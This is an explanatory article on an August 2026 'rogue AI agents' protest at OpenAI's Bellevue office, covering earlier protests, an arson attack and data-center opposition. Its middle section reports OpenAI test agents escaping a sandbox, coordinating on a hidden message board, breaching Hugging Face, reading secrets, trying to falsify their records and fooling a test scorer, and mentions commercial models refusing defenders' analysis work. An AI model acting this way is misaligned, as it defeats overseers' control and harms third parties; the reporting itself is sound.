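# The August 2026 "rogue AI agents" protest at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington

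## OpenAI, its Bellevue office and earlier protests against the company

On Friday 14 August 2026, demonstrators in hot pink vests, playing "AI agents", walked into the lobby of City Center Plaza, the tower in downtown Bellevue, Washington, where the AI company OpenAI has an office. They brought balloons and whistles and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The song was a joke about an incident in July, when two of the company's AI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The protest was the Seattle-area event in "Dump Big Tech", a campaign that held actions in more than 20 US states that month, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

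### OpenAI and some terms

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco and is now one of the largest AI businesses in the world. Fortune (2026) reported in March, citing the Financial Times, that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Greg Brockman its president.

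ChatGPT runs on AI models, programs that get their abilities from training on large amounts of data. An AI agent is a model set up to work through a task in many steps, using software tools and with little human direction. OpenAI's Codex, which writes and changes computer code, is an example. Before releasing a model, a company may measure its abilities in a closed test environment, a computer system cut off from the internet. "Rogue AI" means an AI system acting outside the limits its developers set, and people disagree about whether the term fits what happened in July.

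A data center is a building full of computers, in this case ones that train and run AI models. Opposition to new data centers was a major motivation for Dump Big Tech. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Executives at AI companies have become large donors to super PACs, and two of their donations prompted the boycott campaign QuitGPT, which helped organize the Bellevue protest.

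### The office in Bellevue

Bellevue lies across Lake Washington from Seattle, near Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond and several of Amazon's offices. Both companies have invested in OpenAI and supply it with cloud computing. OpenAI came to Bellevue in 2024 to hire local engineers. In 2025 it bought Statsig, a Bellevue startup, for $1.1 billion. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications, and the startup's team forms the core of the office. In February 2026 GeekWire reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was adding ten floors in City Center Plaza to the two it already had, for a total of 296,000 square feet. The lease is one of the largest an AI company has signed in the region.

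Raji and Bellevue's mayor, Mo Malakoutian, cut the ribbon on Thursday 5 March 2026, joined by several city council members, according to the local news site Downtown Bellevue (2026). OpenAI then had about 250 employees in the region. They occupied two floors, and the company had the option to expand into ten more. The whole space could hold up to 1,400 people, and the office was OpenAI's largest outside San Francisco. GeekWire reported that the teams there work on infrastructure, ChatGPT, research, advertising and partnerships. The building is an ordinary office tower, with a library and a game room on OpenAI's floors. The data centers that the August demonstrators complained about are elsewhere.

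Bellevue had sought out companies like OpenAI. The City of Bellevue tells prospective employers that Washington's constitution prevents it from giving businesses direct financial incentives. Depending on the site, it can instead offer zoning incentives, permission to build more densely, a single point of contact for permits, and grants for transportation or event expenses. GeekWire's report of the opening mentions no concession to OpenAI. In August 2025, the City of Bellevue (2025) announced a partnership with a startup, Govstream.ai, to test whether AI could speed up the city's permitting.

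Malakoutian, an engineer who had spent eight years at Amazon, became mayor in January 2026. About a month later he told GeekWire that companies choose Bellevue for its predictable permits, modern infrastructure and safe streets, and that good schools and parks help chief executives recruit. He wanted businesses to be "an engine that helps pay for" infrastructure, parks and schools. He also said that the "AI hub" label meant little unless it was based on community values, and that small firms should not fall behind. He sided with employers on taxes. The city had written to the state the year before to say that businesses already paid a lot. Asked how the city should balance tech growth with quality of life, he talked about housing, transit and traffic. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned AI safety or AI's electricity use.

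At the ribbon-cutting, the mayor called OpenAI's arrival "a vote of confidence" in the city. The next day OpenAI, the city and the Bellevue Chamber of Commerce held a workshop, the *Small Business AI Jam*, to teach owners of small firms to use ChatGPT for tasks such as bookkeeping and marketing copy. Other AI companies were also moving to Bellevue. The public radio station KUOW reported in *Bellevue becomes destination for AI companies* that Elon Musk's xAI had filed for permits in a nearby tower. Crusoe, which sells cloud computing and AI infrastructure, had opened an office in 2025. Matt McIlwain, a local venture capitalist, thought Bellevue had courted tech firms more actively than Seattle had. OpenAI's new and expanding office, which the mayor had publicly welcomed, would have been one of the best targets near Seattle for a national campaign.

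### Protests at OpenAI's doors, 2024 to July 2026

By then, activists had been protesting at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for two and a half years. The first came mainly because they were worried about safety. Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until someone could show that they were safe. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, led a separate American organization, Pause AI US.

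On Monday, 12 February 2024, Pause AI and a smaller group called No AGI brought dozens of people to the headquarters as employees were leaving work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted an indefinite global pause on work toward AGI "until it's safe". Sam Kirchner, who led No AGI, thought nobody should build AGI at all, partly because people would lose the meaning they get from work.

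The protest was prompted, though, by OpenAI's dealings with the military. In January the company had removed a ban on military use from its usage policy, and reports followed within days that it had taken the Pentagon as a client. The organizers demanded that it drop the Pentagon and take no military clients. This demand was part of their case about safety, and their argument for it was mostly about trust. They reasoned that if a company would rewrite one ethical boundary when convenient, nobody should rely on its other promises, including those about AGI. Elmore made the same complaint about Altman, who had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him and had then survived its attempt to do so in November.

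Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of civil disobedience for abortion rights, were both involved in Pause AI but wanted to break the law in protest, and they soon parted with the group. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024.

Stop AI's best-known early action at OpenAI took place on a Saturday in February 2025. The group had announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, and police arrested three for trespassing. It demanded that the company shut down and that the government permanently ban AGI. FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* records one protester telling a television crew that the company had no proof a smarter-than-human system would stay safe forever, and should never build one without such proof. It is hard to think of a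 technology that could pass that test in advance, so in practice the condition amounts to a ban. The protesters also called for a further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

Stop AI's protests and court cases continued through 2025. In November a member of its legal defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. In early December Reichstadter went to the county jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He had also staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic, the rival AI company that makes Claude.

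QuitGPT began differently. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that a loose group of activists and digital organizers asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in response to public records showing that Greg Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. They soon added a second grievance, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a recruitment tool built on ChatGPT. Neither grievance depended on a belief that AI might get out of control. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organizers said they were "not an anti-AI movement". They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's super PACs, and the company to refuse any use of its AI for mass surveillance of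 Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They promised to end the boycott once OpenAI had met those demands and someone had verified it.

The number of people who joined the campaign is uncertain. In mid-February 2026 the campaign was reporting more than 700,000 supporters, according to Futurism. In the later Psst.org interview, the organizers said four and a half million people had joined "through social media and the petition", but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org wrote in its introduction that the campaign had got over four million people to cancel, which the interview does not support. The organizers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI was only beginning to prepare for a stock market listing that March, so there was no share price to show such a loss. Psst.org verified none of these figures.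 The campaign does seem to have grown quickly and drawn well-known backers, including the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who argued for the boycott in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*.

Much of the growth followed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to change its contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the changes could lead to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such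 as social credit.

The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than those headings. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars using it to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". Read literally, this limit applies only where those rules require human control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limit. It also said that its models would run only in the cloud, never on a weapon itself, and that its own cleared staff would stay involved. On 2 March it announced an amendment that barred intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through data bought from commercial sellers. Whether these safeguards are enough depends a good deal on technical controls that outsiders cannot inspect,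 and the critics were not inclined to trust OpenAI.

On the evening of Tuesday 3 March, about three dozen people gathered outside the headquarters for a protest that QuitGPT supporters had organized at short notice. They chalked "No killer robots" on the sidewalk and urged employees to quit. One protester, Niki Dupuis, told Local News Matters (2026) that nothing she had seen of the deal made her confident that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's.

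For Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, a reporter asked people why they had come and got a wide range of answers. A retired teacher disliked the power of billionaires. A software engineer was angry at the government's treatment of Anthropic. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned of human extinction and said he hoped for a "broad anti-AI coalition". Yet most of the people the reporter met used AI regularly, many every day, and several were loyal customers of Claude. The reporter left unsure that any coalition existed. The crowd was too small for the interviews to represent the millions QuitGPT claimed, but they show that the people who came had little in common beyond their dislike of OpenAI.

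One of them, Perrin Milliken, worked at a climate nonprofit. She had not followed the Pentagon story closely and came largely because of the water and electricity that data centers use. This third complaint had been developing away from OpenAI's offices, in places where companies wanted to build data centers. In February, for instance, 200 people had marched on Virginia's state capital to oppose data centers in the state.

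A larger protest followed on Saturday 11 July 2026, when hundreds of people met at OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) shows banners that read "Stop the AI Race", "Pause AI" and "AI is not inevitable". The marchers, again from the safety movement, objected to the competition among the companies. They saw Anthropic, which some of the protesters in March had admired, as part of the problem.

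Five days later, on Thursday 16 July, OpenAI's employees found body bags outside the company's headquarters. They had reportedly been placed there by Tesla Takedown, which had grown out of protests against Elon Musk, and Stop the Money Pipeline, a coalition that campaigns against the financing of fossil fuels. A banner beside the bags listed the names of children who died when a US bomb hit a school in Iran. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the groups were protesting the tech industry's work for the military and planned similar displays at Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Tesla. A month later, another climate group, the Oil & Gas Action Network, was among the organizers of the Bellevue protest, alongside QuitGPT.

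The groups could protest together more easily than they could agree on what would count as success. A data center that ran entirely on new clean power would address much of the climate complaint but would not address Pause AI's concerns. A loophole-free ban on weapons and surveillance and an end to the political donations would satisfy QuitGPT, but Stop AI would still want the company closed.

### Threats and violence

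OpenAI has also faced threats and at least one violent attack. None of the incidents described below took place at a demonstration, and the criminal allegations had not gone to trial by July 2026.

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside. Callers had warned the police that Kirchner, the co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". WIRED reported that a police scanner recording suggested he might have bought weapons. Hours earlier, a social media post had said he was no longer part of Stop AI. According to Goldman, he disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

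At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, the authorities allege, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. According to the authorities quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he had written about AI's supposed danger to humanity and had traveled to the city intending to kill Altman. Local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026) lists the federal charges as attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. ABC7 San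 Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged in court.

*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that within days some people in Silicon Valley were accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Pause AI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had, however, posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server over two years. In one, from December 2025, he warned that midnight was near and that it was "time to actually act". Pause AI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said that he joined its forum, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", got a firm yes and stopped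 posting. It added that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence. Elmore stressed that Pause AI prohibits violence and vets its volunteers. She had been traveling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that this was too easy. She said that telling anxious young people that extinction is near can radicalize some of them even if nobody recommends violence, and that the November lockdown should have served as a warning. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it was a mistake to group campaigners for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also thought it was dangerous to dismiss the campaigners,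 because ignored grievances can harden.

The facts so far support parts of both views. Moreno-Gama clearly knew the movement's language, and his December message resembles it. But the case of a single defendant, whose mental health is now an issue in court, cannot show that the rhetoric caused the attack, and nothing made public by July suggested that either group had encouraged him. The groups at the center of this argument were concerned with extinction, whereas QuitGPT objected to donations and military contracts.

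The attack changed how companies reacted to hostility of any kind. Dellinger, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, wrote that by July tech executives were hiring round-the-clock security and calling the police over apparent threats, some of them flimsy. Police visited a man in Oklahoma after Anthropic reported him for telling a customer-support chatbot, which would not connect him to a real person, that he would come to the office with his pistol. A few accounts also described strangers apparently trying to sneak into AI companies' offices, but there was little evidence of whether any of them meant harm.

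## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

On Saturday 11 July 2026, the day of the march to the AI companies' offices in San Francisco, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI says that it did not know this at the time, and that on 20 July its staff found the first evidence that its models were responsible.

### The breach and how it came to light

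The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to attack it. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. To get an accurate result, the company turns off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using its models for hacking. The agents were told to attack only practice targets inside a closed test environment.

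The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, and an internal research prototype that it never planned to release. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and agents running on it did most of what followed.

The earliest activity Hugging Face could reconstruct was on Thursday 9 July. By then, agents had got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they used an outside computer as a base. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

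On 16 July Hugging Face made the intrusion public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials (passwords and keys) that its services use. The company said it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It had rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know whose model the agents ran on.

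Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyze it. The analysis required giving real attack code to a model, and the commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused. Forlini (2026) later reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards delayed the defenders, while the attacking agents were running with theirs turned down. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

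OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were still working. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, which showed that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

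OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July and called the incident "unprecedented". It said the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and tried to cheat by getting them from there. The statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alarm on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on 13 July and told the public about it on 16 July.

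On 28 July OpenAI added that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also said that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services. On 29 July OpenAI said that the security company CrowdStrike, the AI evaluation group METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research were helping with the investigation.

### The number of actions and days

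Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. The extract in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. A diagram in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts that total 17,613: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The "more than 17,000 recorded events" in the first disclosure seem to be an earlier count of much the same material.

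Press accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. Some say four days, which is what one gets by subtracting 9 from 13. The time between the first and last recovered actions is just under four days and twelve hours, and Hugging Face later corrected its own wording to about four and a half days. The agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. That stretch is the "weekend" of the first reports, such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI dates the start to 8 July, when by its account agents in the test first reached the public internet. (The first action in Hugging Face's record also falls on the evening of 8 July in San Francisco.)

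The 17,600 figure does not measure damage, because most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face. Investigators could count only the actions they recovered, so the true number may well be higher.

### What the public knew on 14 August, and what came out later

By the day of the Bellevue protest, OpenAI had disclosed much more than it had in July. On 5 August, its staff gave a talk that was added late to the program of Black Hat, a security conference. They said that agents had been passing notes to one another on an improvised message board since May, during training, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July. The software developer Simon Willison found the talk short but detailed enough to build a timeline from. Anyone following the story closely could therefore have known by 14 August that the trouble had been developing for about two months.

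The public learned much more on 26 August about what OpenAI's staff had seen and when. OpenAI's report describes a series of warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
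- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a piece of software that the test environment depended on. Responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.
- OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July how significant the message board was. It conceded that, with hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

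The agents had also got further than the July disclosures suggested. They had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios also highlighted an admission that models had sometimes received a reward in training after getting round a restriction to finish a task, which can teach them to do it again.

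OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Without them, it is hard to say how clearly anyone had told the agents what was off limits.

### The outside assessment

METR and Redwood Research published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%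 of the activity.

The investigators also corrected the explanation that OpenAI had given in July. Some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks, but the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The test's makers had suspected that a few tasks might be impossible, but had not made any so on purpose. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their improperly obtained answers.

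This is the best public evidence about why the agents acted as they did, but it has limits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators said they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They also said that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they called often unreliable. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of the company's response, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of these, although a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

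### Whether the models "went rogue"

Journalists and politicians introduced the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July. Two days later, Rozen (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that OpenAI had announced one of its models had gone rogue.

The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they acted outside the limits their developers set. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the open internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face. The dispute is over what else the word implies and who is to blame.

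Some observers saw the breach as the first real case of an AI system escaping its developers' control, which researchers had long feared. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception. He asked what to expect from much more powerful models if a model of this ability "cannot be contained".

A lot of the evidence supports this reading. The agents acted for days without human direction, and OpenAI did not learn what they had done until a week after Hugging Face shut them out. The transcripts show agents joining the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, easily spotted tests of this. In the August transcripts, the agents discussed at length how to make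 their cheating look legitimate. That makes it hard to believe, as Forlini still could in July, that they might not have considered it cheating.

Other facts count against the more dramatic accounts of the breach. The agents' goal was always a passing score on a test that OpenAI had set, and nothing published suggests that they wanted freedom for its own sake. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was in a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI's loss of control was also temporary. It stopped the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype.

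Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, rejects the idea that the models went rogue. She once worked for OpenAI as a safety contractor and has audited nuclear plants, where engineers physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. She told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because it could still reach a service for downloading software. In an interview posted by the AI Now Institute, she said that people who call the models rogue credit them with an autonomy and intent they do not have. She said this is "a convenient framing" for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable.

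The August report strengthened her case considerably. OpenAI received an alert in June, found a serious compromise on 5 July and was running the tests again two days later. An OpenAI employee had already told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* comes close to her view of the remedy, arguing that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating systems and guarding credentials, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

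Khlaaf goes too far, though, in denying that the agents acted autonomously. Whether or not they had any intent, hundreds of them divided up work and pursued a plan that no person had given them. She also says that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the breach. Physically disconnecting the agents would probably have kept them off the internet, but OpenAI's employee doubted that anyone could patch every route that a creative model might find. Similar failures at other companies are consistent with both views. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same.

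Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities before anyone had connected it with OpenAI, and OpenAI later published a detailed account of its own mistakes. These facts are very hard to reconcile with a theory, which circulated briefly in July, that the breach was a marketing stunt. Willison (2026) linked to a commentary whose title asked whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

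The two serious readings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI lost control of its agents, largely because it built a leaky environment and carried on after warnings. The demonstrators who sang "Happy Rogue Day" relied on the loss-of-control reading. Their joke depends on agents having wills of their own and something to celebrate, a picture Khlaaf thinks flatters the company. The strongest evidence for her reading came out 12 days after they sang. But there is little sign that the word "rogue" has helped OpenAI escape blame. Politicians who use it have mostly gone on to demand more of the company. In the week of the August report, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

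### The AI Kill Switch Act

No law required OpenAI to tell the public about the breach. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored his state's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the breach, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

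On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for a company that ignored an emergency order.

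The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the breach. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in its announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue" and that the bill addressed the resulting problems. GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to have played the minor part in the breach, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known that in July.

A bigger difficulty is that the bill might not have applied. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. The breach began inside a structured test. A lawyer could argue that agents attacking a real company have left the test, but the bill still would not cover the prototype, because OpenAI had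 never offered it to anyone.

The lack of a kill switch was also probably not the problem, because OpenAI could stop its agents and did so soon after it understood what they were doing. The company was slow to notice, and it did not stop them in June and early July when it had reason to. A duty to monitor tests, or to report serious escapes from them, would have addressed the problem more directly.

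At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed in the "lame duck" session before the new Congress takes over in January. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups supporting the bill, said he hoped Democrats would advance it once they controlled both chambers (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

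## The "Dump Big Tech" campaign of August 2026

The Bellevue demonstrators based their joke on the Hugging Face breach, but the national campaign they belonged to grew mostly out of opposition to data centers. By the summer of 2026 that opposition was very large and included many conservatives.

### Opposition to data centers

On 13 May the polling company Gallup published its first results on the subject in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In its March survey, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% favored it. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nearby nuclear power plant, and Gallup has never found more than 63% against one since it began asking in 2001. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons in April, half mentioned data centers' use of resources, especially water and energy.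 About one in five mentioned the effect on local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Supporters mostly hoped for jobs.

Measured opposition to local data centers depends a good deal on how pollsters ask. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 49% opposed in February and March, around the time Gallup found 71%. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, while Gallup asked them to choose a side, which probably explains most of the gap. By June and July, Annenberg's figure had risen to 61%, with majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) opposed.

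State politicians had begun to respond. Earlier in 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a moratorium on new data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on 4 June, and the state had adopted it by mid-July.

The Stop Data Centers Coalition, a new national alliance, held its launch event on 11 June. One of its leading members, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, had sent Congress a letter from more than 230 organizations the previous December asking for a national moratorium. According to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026), more than 500 organizations had since joined the call. The coalition supports a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data centers nationwide. It credits its members with local victories, including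 stopping at least a dozen proposals in Indiana and winning 17 local moratoria in North Carolina.

The largest protests of the summer came from the political right. Humans First, a conservative group that wants stricter rules on AI, called a national day of protest against data centers for Saturday 18 July. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing movement that began in 2009, and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* reported in June that the group had planned rallies in at least 13 places. On the day there were 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Texas had the most, with 18.

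Many of these events were tiny. About a dozen people came to each of the events in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas. An organizer in California's Imperial County counted around 50, in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Humans First had no national count of protesters, so the 142 events show how widely the opposition had spread but are weak evidence of how many people would turn out for it.

Left and right both complained about water, electricity, pollution and companies' secretive deals with local governments, and both thought that politicians were serving rich technology executives. Kremer accused politicians in Washington of "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires", an accusation Dump Big Tech could also have made. Humans First welcomed anyone who wanted to come, and some left-wing organizers did. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything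 But* describes a rally in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where several dozen people stood in heavy rain shouting "We want water, not AI!" A New York Post writer watching the rally thought they looked like "mostly lefties".

Kremer and some of the other July organizers told Reuters that they did not support halting data center approvals as New York had. They wanted developers to be open about their plans, protect water and the environment, offer well-paid union jobs and face consequences for broken promises. The Stop Data Centers Coalition, by contrast, wanted no new data centers until governments had strong protections in place. Some elected Republicans did not share Kremer's view and had sponsored bills to pause data centers in Maryland and Oklahoma. By July, Texas had stopped issuing permits for large ones.

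The two sides also linked data centers to different larger causes. Humans First says it is fighting for an "America First AI policy". The groups behind Dump Big Tech blamed technology companies for climate change and for helping the Trump administration deport immigrants. A conservative who disliked a local data center might well have marched on 18 July but not joined the August campaign.

### The campaign and its demand

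No single organization seems to have been in charge of Dump Big Tech. People's Action Institute, a national network of grassroots groups, was one of the main organizers, but it probably did not start the campaign alone, since it told supporters in July that it was "joining" a national week of action in August. People's Action named two partners, the Athena Coalition, which began as an alliance against Amazon's power, and Make the Road States, which organizes immigrant and working-class communities. Other groups ran their own parts of the campaign. Kairos Action, an advocacy group, sponsored a letter-writing drive, and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement worked with QuitGPT in Washington, D.C.

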